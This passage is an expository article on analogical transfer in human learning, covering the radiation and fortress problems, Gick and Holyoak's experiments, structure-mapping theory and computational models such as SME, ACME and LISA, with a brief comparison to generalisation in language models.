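# Schemas and analogy in human learning as a reference point for machine generalisation

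## The radiation problem and the basic ideas of transfer

Transfer of learning is the effect of earlier learning on performance in a new task or setting. Teachers rely on it when they expect a method from one lesson to help in the next, and psychologists have studied it experimentally since about 1900. In one form, transfer by analogy, a person solves a new problem by carrying over the solution of an old one that has the same structure, though the two problems may be about different things. People can do this, but they often fail to think of the old problem.

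The best-known laboratory example is the radiation problem, which the German psychologist Karl Duncker devised. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave it to students in roughly this form. A doctor has a patient with a malignant tumour in the stomach. Surgery is impossible, and the patient will die unless the doctor destroys the tumour. A certain kind of ray can destroy it if the rays reach it all at once at a high enough intensity, but at that intensity they also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. Weaker rays harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. How can the doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour without destroying the healthy tissue?

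One good answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time. Each ray is too weak to harm the tissue in its path, but their effects add up where they meet. This is the convergence solution, which Gick and Holyoak called the dispersion solution in 1980. Few people find it unaided. Gick and Holyoak, citing Duncker, report that only 2 of his 42 participants reached it, both after prompting. Far more proposed sending strong rays down an open passage such as the oesophagus (29%) or operating to clear a path (40%). People seem to miss the convergence solution partly because they do not think of a ray as divisible. Duncker got more convergence solutions when he replaced the word "rays" with "particles".

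Gick and Holyoak then wrote a story with the same solution. A dictator rules a small country from a fortress at its centre, surrounded by farms and villages, with roads running out in every direction. A general has an army big enough to capture the fortress if it all attacks together. But the dictator has mined the roads so that his own troops and workers can cross safely in small groups, while a large force would set off the mines, wreck the road and bring retaliation on the villages. The general therefore splits his army into small groups and sends each to the head of a different road. At his signal they all advance, reach the fortress at the same time and capture it.

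Ten students read this story and then tried to solve the radiation problem, with instructions to use the story as a hint. All ten proposed the convergence solution, while none of the ten students who had read no story did. The groups were tiny, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance. Students could reread the story whenever they liked, and the experimenter reminded those who were stuck to use it. The experiment therefore measured how well people can use an analogy they are given, not how often they would think of one themselves.

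### Source, target and schema

The source (some psychologists say "base") is the earlier situation, here the general's story. The target is the new problem, here the patient with the tumour. Surface features are the objects, setting and wording of a problem, such as a fortress in a war or a tumour in a patient. They can change without changing the solution. Relational structure is the pattern of relations, above all causal ones, that makes the solution work. The story and the problem share almost no surface features, but their relational structures are closely parallel, as this condensed version of Gick and Holyoak's comparison shows.

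| Part of the structure | General's story (source) | Radiation problem (target) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Capture the fortress with an army | Destroy the tumour with rays |
| Why full force fails | A large force on one road sets off the mines | Strong rays along one path destroy healthy tissue |
| Why weak force fails | One small group cannot take the fortress | One weak ray does not affect the tumour |
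| Solution | Many small groups converge by different roads | Many weak rays converge from different directions |

The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Analogy* (2025), defines analogy as similarity in which the "same system of relations holds across different sets of elements", whether or not the elements themselves are alike.

A schema is a stored description of a type of problem and its solution, without the details of any one example. A schema for convergence problems would roughly describe a target that takes a large force to overcome, where a large force along one path would damage something that has to survive. The solution is to send many small forces along different paths so that they meet at the target. This description doesn't mention a general or a doctor, so it would apply to either one's problem.

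Transfer is spontaneous when it occurs without a hint that the earlier example is relevant. Transfer can also do harm, which psychologists call negative transfer. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes puzzles by Luchins and Luchins in which people had to measure out a set amount of water using three jars. One group first worked through five problems that could all be solved with the same long formula. On later problems with a much shorter solution, adults in this group still used the long formula 74% of the time, while adults without that practice used the shorter solution every time.

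### The stages, and how each can fail

Gick and Holyoak divided analogical problem solving into three steps: representing the story and the problem, mapping one onto the other, and using the mapping to build a solution. For this analysis, they assumed that the solver already had the story in mind. Gentner's list starts earlier, with retrieval from memory, and ends with checking the result. In her account, a schema can form during mapping. If we count schema formation as a separate stage, abstraction, the two accounts together give five stages: encoding, retrieval, mapping, inference with adaptation, and abstraction.

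Encoding happens when a person first encounters the source and forms a mental representation of it. One reader may store a story about troops and mines, while another stores one about a force too dangerous to use as a single unit. Both have understood the story, but the second reader's version is closer to the radiation problem. Gick and Holyoak suggested that a person who learns a story for a memory test, paying attention to its exact wording, may store a version too detailed to match the new problem well.

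Retrieval means bringing the source to mind when one encounters the target. In the experiment with ten students, the instructions pointed them to the story. Outside the laboratory nobody points out the useful memory, and Gick and Holyoak distinguished two ways retrieval can fail. A person may be unable to find the story in memory, or may remember it but not notice that it is relevant to the tumour. A hint greatly raises the rate of transfer, which suggests that many people who fail without one remember the story and could have used it.

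In mapping, the solver works out which parts of the source correspond to which parts of the target. When the two come from very different fields, the objects give little guidance, so Gick and Holyoak expected people to start from a relation that the two share. For example, the fortress lies in the middle of the country and the tumour lies inside the body, so the solver can pair the fortress with the tumour and expect them to keep playing parallel roles. Someone who wrongly matched the mines with the tumour, because each is the dangerous thing in its story, would get no help from the general's plan.

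After finding a correct mapping, the solver has to copy the general's action across, putting the doctor in place of the general and the rays in place of the army. The copied action then needs adaptation, because a doctor cannot order a ray to divide as a general can order an army. The solver may have to think of using several machines that each emit a weak ray. The solver also has to check the result, because an analogy does not guarantee that its conclusions are true. By Gentner's criteria, an inference must follow the mapping consistently, must not contradict what the solver knows about the target, and should serve the goal if there is one.

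Such a check mattered in one of Gick and Holyoak's conditions. Another ten students read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines and takes his whole army through it. The general's problem matches the doctor's just as well as before, but the matching solution is to cut a passage to the tumour, and the doctor cannot operate. Eight of the ten proposed an operation of this kind anyway, compared with five of the ten students who had read no story. The scorers counted every suggestion, including those that students went on to reject, so some may have changed their minds. Still, the story seems to have led students to suggest a solution that the problem had already ruled out.

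Abstraction means storing a schema, and a solver can succeed without it. A student may copy the general's plan move by move and afterwards remember only two separate stories. Gick and Holyoak proposed that someone who met several convergence problems might in time derive a schema from them, and could then match the next problem directly to the schema without recalling any one story. Later experiments supported the general idea by showing that two examples work better than one. The variability of the examples is how much they differ from one another, and in which features.

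A failure at any stage before abstraction can leave the radiation problem unsolved, so experimenters cannot tell from the number of wrong answers which stage failed. To find out, they have to intervene at one stage and leave the others alone, for instance by giving a hint or by changing what people do with the source when they first read it.

### Identical elements, principles and schemas

Psychologists were arguing about what carries over from one task to another long before anyone used the radiation problem in this way. Around 1900, many educators believed in "formal discipline", the idea that hard subjects such as Latin strengthen the mind in general, much as exercise strengthens a muscle. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They measured people's skill at one task, gave them long practice at a similar task, and then measured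 the first skill again. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s*, and were then retested on marking other kinds of words. In another, they estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. For all but one participant, practice on rectangles helped less with other shapes of similar size than with shapes like the practised ones.

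Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that "spread of practice occurs only where identical elements are concerned", meaning elements that the two tasks share. On this view, skill at addition helps with multiplication because multiplying involves adding. Similarly, someone who notices that he always guesses too low when judging the size of rectangles can correct for this with triangles too, and the habit of correction is the identical element. They held that practice brings no further, general gain in "judgement" or "attention".

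A much later case fits their view well. The National Research Council recounts how Ericsson and colleagues trained a college student for more than a year to remember strings of digits. He went from remembering about seven digits to more than seventy. He knew a great deal about running and learned to break the strings into race times, so that 3591 became a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. When the experimenters gave him letters instead, he could again remember only about seven.

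Charles Judd thought that this left out the most important thing people can carry over, an understanding of why a method works. In an experiment reported in 1908, he and a colleague named Scholckow had two groups of boys throw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target is not where it appears to be. One group heard an explanation of this bending, called refraction, and the other simply practised. With the target 12 inches down, the two groups did about equally well, because even the boys who knew the theory had to practise throwing the dart. When the experimenters reduced the depth to 4 inches, the boys who knew the principle adjusted quickly, while the others went on making large errors.

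Textbooks still tell this story, but the evidence for it is thin. Judd published no figures, and did not report how many boys took part or exactly what he told them. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a similar experiment with ninety eighth-grade boys, using an air gun because darts tended to bounce off the water. They set the target at a depth of 6 inches and then at 2. Boys without an explanation needed 9.1 shots on average to master the first depth and 6.0 to master the second. Boys with the fullest explanation, which included a sentence on how depth changes the target's apparent position, needed 7.7 and 4.6. Knowing the principle did seem to help, but it helped from the start, and every group improved by about three shots from the first depth to the second. This supports Judd less strongly than his own account does, because in his account the benefit appeared only when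 the depth changed. The differences between groups were also modest, and only the difference between the fullest explanation and no explanation at the second depth was fairly secure statistically.

The two positions are closer than they seem. If a boy takes the thought "deeper water shifts the image further" from one depth to the other, that thought is an element common to both tasks. How far the positions differ depends on what counts as an element. If only objects and movements count, the general's story should not help the doctor, since armies and rays share neither. If relations also count, the identical-elements view can allow for analogy, but we then need to explain how people notice and store relations.

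The idea of the schema comes from a third line of work, on memory. In one of the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett's procedures, a person recalled a story, a second person later recalled that version, and so on along a chain. The story changed and became simpler as it was passed on. From such results, Bartlett argued in *Remembering* (1932) that people reconstruct the past with the help of schemas. McGraw Hill's *Reconstructive Memory & Schema Theory* quotes his definition of a schema as "an active organisation of past reactions, or of past experiences". Psychologists now often use the word for a structure in the head that stores information, which, according to Wagoner in *The Constructive Mind*, is the notion Bartlett was trying to overcome. Research on analogy mostly follows this newer usage, as does the term "convergence schema" above.

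### The same question about trained networks

Neural networks, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, also learn from examples, and researchers want to know what they carry over to out-of-distribution cases, which differ in kind from the training examples. A trained model can take in new examples in two main ways. Fine-tuning trains it further on them, which changes its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In-context learning puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Human results are a useful comparison partly because experiments on people already offer ways to separate a failure of retrieval from a failure of mapping. People also often miss analogies, so a model that misses one is not necessarily unlike a person. A correct answer alone does not show whether a model found the shared structure or had already seen the answer.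 Gentner describes a dispute over two early models, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 did well on a set of analogy problems, but Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that both models did much worse than people on similar problems that were not in the training data.

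## How one situation is mapped onto another

A student who has the general's story to read and a hint to use it could still pair the general with the patient, since both are people, and make no progress. Much of the later work on how people find the right pairs starts from a theory that Gentner (1983) proposed in *Structure-Mapping* for all kinds of analogies.

### Attributes, relations and connected systems

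Gentner argued that the strength of an analogy depends on the relations two situations share, not on how many features they have in common. She illustrated this with arithmetic, where 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4, and also as 200 is to 400. The number 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, but the first analogy is no better than the second because only the relation "twice as great" matters. Similarly, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else, and the analogy is no better if both are also cylindrical.

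The theory therefore classifies a person's knowledge of a situation by its form. An attribute, such as LARGE(x), describes one thing, while a relation, such as COLLIDE(x, y), links two or more. Relations between objects are first-order, and higher-order relations take statements as their terms. For example, CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] means that x's collision with y made y strike z. In the general's story, "the dictator is ruthless" expresses an attribute, and "the fortress lies in the middle of the country" expresses a first-order relation. "The mines prevent a full-scale attack" expresses a higher-order relation because it connects one statement (a large force sets off the mines) with another (the whole army attacks along one road).

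These distinctions concern how people think about a situation, and a logician might draw them differently. For example, calling something "large" implicitly compares it with others of its kind, so one could write "large" as a two-term relation. Gentner still counts it as an attribute when someone calls the sun large for a star, because the typical star, with which the sun is being compared, is not part of the solar system.

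When people carry knowledge from the source to the target, they drop the attributes of the objects and try to keep the relations between them. They cannot keep every relation, and Gentner proposed that they favour those belonging to a system connected by higher-order relations, a preference she called systematicity. Her main example compares a hydrogen atom to the solar system. People don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow, because yellowness is an attribute of the sun. "Hotter than" and "more massive than" are both relations between the sun and a planet, but people carry over only "more massive than", which belongs to the connected system.

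The sun's mass, unlike its temperature, is connected to the other facts about the system. If the planet were the more massive of the two, the sun would revolve around the planet. If the attraction were weaker, the distance would grow. The gravitational force is G·m₁·m₂/R², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, R is the distance between them and G is a constant. The electric force between nucleus and electron has the same form, with charges in place of the masses. In both systems, a body's acceleration is the force divided by its mass, so the lighter body revolves around the heavier one. Gentner assumed that people can often sense which facts are connected without knowing the equations.

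Two further conditions constrain a mapping. One-to-one correspondence means that each element of the source has at most one partner in the target, and vice versa. Parallel connectivity means that matching two relations also requires matching their arguments, role by role. If "the planet revolves around the sun" matches "the electron revolves around the nucleus", then the planet must match the electron and the sun must match the nucleus.

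The same distinctions separate analogy from other kinds of similarity. Another star system resembles ours in both attributes and relations, so the similarity is literal. A sunflower looks like the sun but shares no relations with it, and Gentner called this a mere-appearance match. Analogy and literal similarity lie on a continuum, because two situations with the same relations become more literally similar as their objects become more alike.

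Some of the early evidence that people prefer relations came from their explanations of comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb". Judges classified each statement in the explanations as an attribute or a relation. Relations outnumbered attributes, but not when the same people simply described the objects. People also rated a comparison as more apt when they had written more relational information about it. These results provide little evidence about connected systems, but Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, cite a study in which eight-year-olds, though not five-year-olds, did better at difficult mappings when the source formed a connected system. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) hold that one-to-one mapping and systematicity recur across many mental tasks, from visual perception to reasoning.

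Attributes still affect how hard mapping is. According to Gentner's 2025 review, people map more easily when corresponding objects look alike, and less easily when non-corresponding objects look alike. So "drop the attributes" is a better description of the interpretation people reach than of what influences them along the way.

### The general and the doctor, line by line

Gick and Holyoak broke the general's story and the radiation problem into short statements and lined them up. A condensed version shows where the two agree and differ.

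| General's story | Radiation problem | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fortress is in the centre of the country | The tumour is inside the body | Same relation |
| Many roads lead to the fortress | (nothing) | No counterpart |
| The general wants to capture the fortress with his army | The doctor wants to destroy the tumour with rays | Similar relation |
| Mines would destroy a large force on one road | Strong rays along one path would destroy healthy tissue | Same relation, different roles |
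| So the whole army cannot attack along one road | So the doctor cannot send strong rays along one path | Same relation |
| Capture takes the whole army, so one small group would fail | Destruction takes strong rays, so one weak ray would fail | Same relation |
| The general divides the army into small groups | The doctor divides the rays into weak rays | Solver must infer it |
| The groups converge on the fortress by different roads | The weak rays converge on the tumour from different directions | Solver must infer it |

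Even the easy rows require the solver to make inferences. The solver reads only that the tumour is in the stomach, and has to know that the stomach is inside the body. The solver also has to conclude from the story that one small group would fail. Capturing is not the same as destroying, so the solver has to see that both are ways of overcoming something.

The inference comes from the last two rows, where the solver constructs the right-hand statements by substituting the doctor and the rays for the general and the army. The problem does not contain these statements.

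The roads, which make the general's plan possible, are harder to map because the problem does not mention any paths to the tumour. The solver has to add them. Several students in Gick and Holyoak's first experiment pointed to the story's phrase about roads radiating "like spokes on a wheel". One of them extended it to three dimensions and imagined "a whole ball of spokes going in". Gick and Holyoak accepted that a mental picture of this kind may help people map the story onto the problem in a way that a list of matched statements would not capture.

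The analogy fails in the fourth row. In the story, the mines endanger the army, while in the problem, the rays endanger the healthy tissue. Matching these statements role by role, as parallel connectivity requires, pairs the mines with the rays and the army with the tissue. But everywhere else the army pairs with the rays, and one-to-one correspondence does not allow it to pair with both.

Gick and Holyoak's solution is to describe both situations a little more abstractly. At the level of "something rules out using full force along one path", the army and the rays play the same part again, and the description leaves out why full force is ruled out. But a description can also be too abstract. One student read a version in which the general learns of an unmined supply road and sends his whole army down it, and concluded only that the general "had other information", so the doctor might need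 some new information too. This correspondence is correct but doesn't help treat a tumour. Gick and Holyoak suggested that the best level of abstraction is the one at which the two situations correspond most fully.

### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Falkenhainer and colleagues turned Gentner's theory into a computer program, the Structure-Mapping Engine. The program only does the mapping, so someone has to give it both situations as lists of statements. A later two-stage model of retrieval, though, uses the same program to choose among memories.

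One worked example compares water flow with heat flow. In the source situation, water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is greater. The source description also states that the beaker is wider than the vial and that water is a liquid with a flat top. In the target situation, heat flows along a bar from coffee to an ice cube. The coffee is hotter than the ice cube and, like the water, is a liquid with a flat top. The target description doesn't include a cause for the heat flow.

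The program begins with local matches, and at this stage it ignores contradictions. It pairs statements that contain the identical relation, "greater than" with "greater than" and "flow" with "flow". It then pairs the things that fill the same slots in those statements. Quantities such as pressure and temperature can match even though they are different, as long as they fill the same slot. This produces fourteen local matches, several of them incompatible. Temperature has both pressure and diameter as partners, because the water list has two "greater than" statements. Coffee pairs with the beaker, as the place the flow comes from, and also with the water, because both are liquids. (Falkenhainer and colleagues let the program match attributes here to show how it handles them. Their rules for pure analogy match attributes only when they are part of a larger structure.)

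Next the program looks for consistent clusters. For each local match, it works out which pairs of objects the match requires and which other matches those pairs exclude. Matching the two flows requires four pairs: beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube, water with heat, and pipe with bar. Matching the two liquids requires pairing water with coffee, so this match cannot join the same cluster. The program also discards any match whose arguments do not match and breaks up any that is self-contradictory.

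It then merges the clusters, starting with those that belong to the same structure in the source. For example, a single "cause" statement covers both the pressure difference and the flow of water, so it joins their matches. Next, it joins any other clusters that do not conflict and keeps only the largest combinations. Three rival interpretations remain. The first matches pressure with temperature and water with heat, the second matches diameter with temperature, and the third matches water with coffee because both are liquids with flat tops.

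For each interpretation, the program looks for candidate inferences, which are parts of the source that connect to the matched structure but have no counterpart in the target. In the pressure interpretation, the "cause" statement is one of these. The program copies it to the target, replacing its terms with their counterparts, and so produces the inference that the difference in temperature causes the flow of heat. If a copied statement mentions an object that has no counterpart, the program inserts a placeholder for an unknown object. The program cannot determine whether an inference is true.

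The program's last step is to score the interpretations. Each local match gets some points of its own and passes 80% of its score down to the matches for its arguments, so pairs of objects at the bottom of a deep structure receive points from every level above them. The score of an interpretation is the sum of the scores of its matches. The pressure interpretation scores highest, ahead of the one based on diameter (3.94) and the one based on the two liquids (2.44). The program therefore favours connected systems without any built-in knowledge of pressure, heat or causes.

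Connected descriptions also make the program faster. In the worst case, when the two lists are flat and repeat the same relation many times, the number of combinations to check grows with the factorial of the number of items. When the statements are deeply nested and the relations varied, most combinations contradict themselves early, so few are left to check.

The general's story shows how strict these rules are. Relations must match exactly, so someone would first have to describe capturing the fortress and destroying the tumour with the same word, such as "overcome". Suppose the two lists also state that the danger of destruction prevents an attack at full strength. To match these two "prevent" statements, the program would have to pair the army with the healthy tissue in one part and with the rays in another. It would therefore reject the match and keep only its consistent parts. The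 program could still carry over the general's plan as a candidate inference, but it could also carry over the false idea that something would destroy the rays, because it copies unmatched parts of the source whether or not they are useful. One student in the first experiment said something similar, that the rays cannot all pass through the body at once "or they blow up", although he may just have been speaking loosely.

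The program's results depend heavily on how someone writes the descriptions. Falkenhainer and colleagues note that "the block is red" and "the colour of the block equals red" are logically equivalent, yet the program treats them differently. The philosopher David Chalmers and his colleagues Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made this their main objection in 1992. They argued that the hard part of analogy is finding a suitable description, and that a person had already done this for the program. Their objection limits what a successful run can prove, but it does not show that the account of mapping is wrong.

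### Softer rules and limited memory: ACME and LISA

In 1989 Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed a rival model, the Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine, or ACME. It is a network with one unit for each possible pair of elements, such as army with rays or army with tissue. Units that support one another are joined by excitatory links, and units for competing pairs of the same element by inhibitory ones. Pairs that have similar meanings or matter to the solver's goal get extra support. Activation spreads through the network until it settles, and the most active units make up the mapping.

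The main difference from the Structure-Mapping Engine is that ACME allows any requirement to be outweighed by others. In the radiation problem, several statements support pairing the army with the rays, and only the statement about destruction supports pairing the army with the tissue, so the network should favour the first pair. The statement about destruction counts slightly against that pair, but the network can keep both the statement and the structure above it. Likewise, "capture" and "destroy" can match to some degree without being rewritten as the same word.

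The two models therefore make different predictions about relations and attributes with unrelated meanings. Holyoak and Thagard used puzzles roughly like this one. Ann is tall and clever, Ben is clever, and Cal is tall and shy. Rex is hungry, Fido is hungry and friendly, and Spot is friendly and frisky. The task is to work out which person corresponds to which dog. Ben and Rex have only one attribute each, so clever goes with hungry. Ann must then be Fido, tall goes with friendly, and Cal is Spot. The original Structure-Mapping Engine finds no matches because no word appears on both sides. ACME can solve such puzzles from the pattern alone, and so can people, with some effort. A defender of Gentner's theory could reply that this is a logic puzzle, which people may solve by deliberate elimination rather than by the process they use to understand analogies.

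The models also differ in the role they give to goals. In ACME, the solver's goals can change the mapping itself. In Gentner's account, goals affect how a person describes the situations beforehand and which interpretation she finds useful afterwards, but the matching in between depends only on structure. This difference is hard to test, because an experimenter who changes people's goals probably also changes how they describe the situations.

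People have trouble holding two whole situations in mind at once, but neither model, in its original form, includes this limit. John Hummel and Holyoak built it into LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), a model they published in 1997. To represent "the army attacks the fortress", LISA has to encode which is the attacker and which the attacked. It does this by firing the units for "attacker" and "army" together, and the units for "attacked" and "fortress" together at a different moment. Only about four to six such pairs can stay distinct at one time, enough for two or three simple statements.

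LISA therefore has to map a few statements at a time. The statements it activates from one situation activate parts of the other that share some of their meaning. The model strengthens the links between parts that are active together before moving on to the next few statements. Pairs it finds early influence the ones it finds later, so LISA predicts that the order and grouping of statements should matter, whereas ACME in its original form processes everything at once and predicts no such effect. If LISA is right, a student who thinks about the mines, the blocked attack and the division of the army together should do better than one who considers the same facts separately, among unrelated details.

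Experiments give this some support. Mark Keane and colleagues reported in 1994 that people solved puzzles like the one about Ann and Rex faster when the individual with a single attribute came first. James Waltz and colleagues found in 2000 that people who had to keep other material in mind while comparing two pictures made fewer matches based on an object's role and more based on its appearance. Structure-mapping theory is compatible with both results, but needs an added account of memory to explain them. The models agree on the basic idea that people line up similar relations and pair objects by the roles they play, and Gentner's review describes considerable convergence.

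### How much of the mapping people need

All three models find more correspondences than a person may need. Someone could go straight to the general's solution, match the army and the fortress to parts of the new problem, and ignore the rest. Gick and Holyoak called this a solution-focusing strategy, and they saw signs of it when students thought aloud. One student suggested repeated treatments with weak rays and then got stuck. When the experimenter suggested going back to the story, the student noticed that the general "divides his army into different small groups" and almost immediately proposed weak rays from many directions. The student did not mention the mines, the villages or any other similarity between the two problems.

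Their second experiment tested whether the rest of the mapping makes a difference. They gave booklets to 143 students in introductory psychology classes. One group read the usual story about attacking the fortress. A second group read about a general whose dictator demands a parade that every region of the country can see and hear at the same time, and threatens to demote him if it is not impressive enough. This general also divides his army, sends the parts down different roads and has them arrive at the fortress together. The two stories describe this solution in almost the same words. But the parade story has no enemy to overcome and no mines, and it hardly matters that the troops meet at the fortress. A third group read no story. Both story groups learned that the story might contain a hint and could look back at it whenever they liked.

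Of those who read the attack story, 76% gave the convergence solution, compared with 49% of those who read the parade story and 8% of those who read neither. These figures include partial answers, which had to mention rays from different directions but could leave out that the rays were weak or arrived at the same time. For complete answers, the figures were 57%, 31% and 8%.

The parade story helped students a great deal even though most of its problem has no counterpart in the doctor's, so people can evidently take a solution from a source that matches only in part. The attack story helped even more, so correspondences between the problems also matter. Separate groups of students rated how likely each story was to make them think of various solutions, and the ratings for the two stories did not differ reliably. This is evidence against the alternative explanation, that the parade story simply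 brings the convergence solution to mind less readily. Gick and Holyoak could not tell which correspondences mattered most, because the parade story removes several at once. Even with a close analogy, a hint and the text in front of them, about a quarter of the students did not find the solution.

The stories also narrowed what students considered. Those who read no story suggested 2.12 other solutions on average, compared with 1.17 for those who read about the attack. About 28% of the students without a story thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who read about the attack.

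In the third experiment, students had to supply the source solution themselves. They read only the first half of the attack story and suggested what the general might do. They then worked on the radiation problem, with the advice that their answers to the first problem might help. Of the 45 students whose answers counted, 22 had the general send small groups down different roads. Nine of these 22 (41%) then gave a full or partial convergence solution for the tumour, compared with three of the other 23 (13%).

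As Gick and Holyoak pointed out, this comparison is only correlational. Students who are good at one problem may also be good at the other. Some of the effect is probably real, though, because the students as a group found the convergence solution more often than those who had read no story in the previous experiment. Still, 41% is well short of the 76% who succeeded with a ready-made solution. This may be because students suggested about three plans each for the general, so the useful one was mixed in with others. Some plans also matched the tumour problem badly. In several, the small groups gathered near the fortress before attacking, but rays cannot be gathered outside a tumour and held there.

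Students also carried over bad solutions. Of the 24 who proposed that the general send small groups one after another down a single road, ten (42%) then suggested spreading the radiation out over time, compared with three of the other 21 students (14%). The mapping is sound, but the treatment would not work because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

### From a mapping to a solution

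A person can have the right mapping and still not solve the problem. In *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, Novick and Holyoak (1991) gave some students the mapping to separate finding it from using it.

The students first learned a method for solving a problem about a vegetable garden. A couple finds that dividing their plants into groups of 10, 4 or 5 always leaves 2 over, while groups of 6 come out even. The students had to find the smallest possible number of plants. The lowest common multiple of 10, 4 and 5 is 20. Adding 2 to the multiples of 20 gives 22, which is not divisible by 6, and then 42, which is, so the answer is 42.

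The target problem was about a marching band. Rows of 12, 8 or 3 leave one person over, rows of 5 come out even, and the band has between 45 and 200 members. By the same method, the lowest common multiple is 24, and adding 1 to its multiples gives 25, 49, 73, 97, 121 and 145. Both 25 and 145 are divisible by 5, but 25 is too small, so the band has 145 members.

One group of students tried the band problem without a hint. A second group was told that the garden problem was similar and that they should use it. A third was also told which ideas corresponded, for example that band members are like plants. The last group was told which numbers corresponded: 12, 8 and 3 were like 10, 4 and 5; 1 was like 2; and 5 was like 6. In that order, 19%, 35%, 37% and 50% of the students in each group carried the method over successfully.

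Telling students which ideas corresponded helped them little more than just pointing out the garden problem. Novick and Holyoak took this to mean that most students could find those correspondences themselves. Giving students the numerical correspondences helped more, but only half of them carried the method over fully, and another 40% earned partial credit. Even with these correspondences, students had to adapt the method by finding a new common multiple, continuing further along the series and keeping within the size limits of the band.

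A small pilot study by Novick and Holyoak suggests that forgetting the method was not the main obstacle to transfer. They showed the garden problem again to 11 students who had never managed to transfer its method, and asked them to recall it. Nine could, up to two hours after first learning it. In a second experiment, in which every student knew which earlier problem to use, skill in mathematics predicted success, but a general test of analogical reasoning did not. That makes sense if much of the difficulty lies in reworking a procedure, which requires knowledge of the subject.

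Counting correct answers would not have revealed any of this. About 60% of the students solved the band problem, with no reliable difference between the groups. Students who did not use the garden method had enough time to search through multiples of one of the given numbers. Those who did use it averaged 6.2 minutes, compared with 8.8 for students who solved the problem correctly by other methods. Novick and Holyoak had to read the students' working to find out who had used the analogy.

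They also asked the students what the two solutions had in common, and later gave them a harder problem of the same type, about seashells. Of the students who had described the shared method poorly, 20% used at least part of it on the new problem, compared with 57% of those with middling descriptions and 77% of those with good ones. The link remained after accounting for the students' scores on a mathematics admissions test. But students were not assigned to form good or poor descriptions, so this result alone does not show that a better description causes better transfer.

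## Why people fail to recall a relevant example

Most of the students described so far knew which earlier story or problem might help them, and many could look back at it. In their fourth experiment, Gick and Holyoak took away the text and, for some students, the hint. The instructions said the study had two parts, a memory test for stories and then some problem solving. Students had three minutes to study each of three stories and then up to 15 minutes to write it out from memory. The general's story came second, the position Gick and Holyoak thought would make it hardest to use later. The first story was about a wine merchant who floats down a flooded river on a raft made of his barrels, and the third was about identical twins who cheat in a race. After a short break, everyone tried the radiation problem. For 12 of the students, the instructions also said that one of the stories might give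 them a hint.

Eleven of these 12 found the full convergence solution. Only three of the 15 students without the hint found any version of it, and two of those three gave partial versions and reported that they had not considered using the stories. So probably only one of the 15 noticed the analogy and used it to solve the problem. Two others said they had used the general's story, but only vaguely, and one of them wrote that it "showed a unique way to attack a problem".

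Forgetting the story cannot explain the gap. Gick and Holyoak divided the general's story into 43 statements and counted how many each student had written down. The average was 32.1 for students with the hint and 33.5 for those without it. All 27 students recalled that many roads radiated from the fortress like spokes on a wheel, the detail that several students in the first experiment had found very helpful.

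The groups were too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the difference between 11 of 12 and 3 of 15 is too large to put down to chance. Students given the hint knew that one of three stories might help, so they could try each in turn. Nobody can do that with everything they remember, so the experiment probably overstates how well people find a useful memory when they know they should look for one.

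### Remembering a story without noticing that it helps

In their fifth experiment, Gick and Holyoak tried to make the analogy easier to notice by dropping the other two stories and giving 20 students the radiation problem before the general's story. These students worked on the problem for ten minutes, stopped to study the story and write it out, and then went back to the problem. This sequence resembled anecdotes about inventors who stumble on the right clue in the middle of their work.

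Of the 20 students who started on the problem before reading the story, two solved it before they read the story, seven solved it when they came back to it, six solved it only after the experimenter told them to use the story, and five never solved it. Of the 17 students who read the story first, seven solved the problem without a hint, six needed the hint and four never solved it. Starting on the problem first therefore made no visible difference. Another ten students took a break from the problem to memorise the story about the twins, and none of them solved it afterwards, so the break alone did not help.

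Across both story groups, 43% solved the problem before the hint, compared with 20% in the fourth experiment. The other stories may have interfered there, but the difference could be due to chance, and the position of the general's story had also changed.

The students who read the story between attempts at the tumour problem had written it out just before they returned to the problem. The story was fresh in their minds, but many still did not connect it with the tumour. A person can fail to find a source in memory or fail to notice that it is relevant. They could also consider it and wrongly reject it.

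Perfetto, Bransford and Franks (1983), in *Constraints on access in a problem solving context*, tested this last possibility with riddles. One riddle is about a man who has married twenty women in his town, all of them still living, without ever getting a divorce. Some people had earlier read, among other sentences, that a minister marries several people a week. That sentence nearly gives the answer, yet such clues helped little unless the experimenter said they were relevant. Perfetto and colleagues concluded that people had failed to use the clues, rather than recalling and then rejecting them. The riddles involve no distant analogy, so the difficulty of mapping one field onto another cannot fully explain the failures with the general's story.

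Students may fail to recall the story partly because the task changes. In the two experiments, they learned the story for a memory test and then met the radiation problem in what looked like a separate exercise. Spencer and Weisberg studied this effect in *Context-dependent effects on analogical transfer* (1986). They found no transfer to the radiation problem when a delay or a change of context separated it from the source, according to Holyoak and Koh's *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (1987). Bassok and Holyoak (1989) point out that context includes a person's expectations as well as the physical setting. A student who expects a memory test has no reason to think about other uses for the story.

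This casts some doubt on the successes too. Holyoak and Koh noted that in a typical experiment about 30% of students solve the radiation problem after reading the general's story but before any hint, while about 10% solve it without the story. That leaves about 20% who may have used the analogy spontaneously. But they read the story and the problem one after the other in the same session, so some may have guessed that the experimenter meant the two to be connected. *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) showed that, within a single experiment, comparing two stories can produce transfer without a hint, but the effect shrank or disappeared when the context changed.

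### The stories people recall and the stories they value

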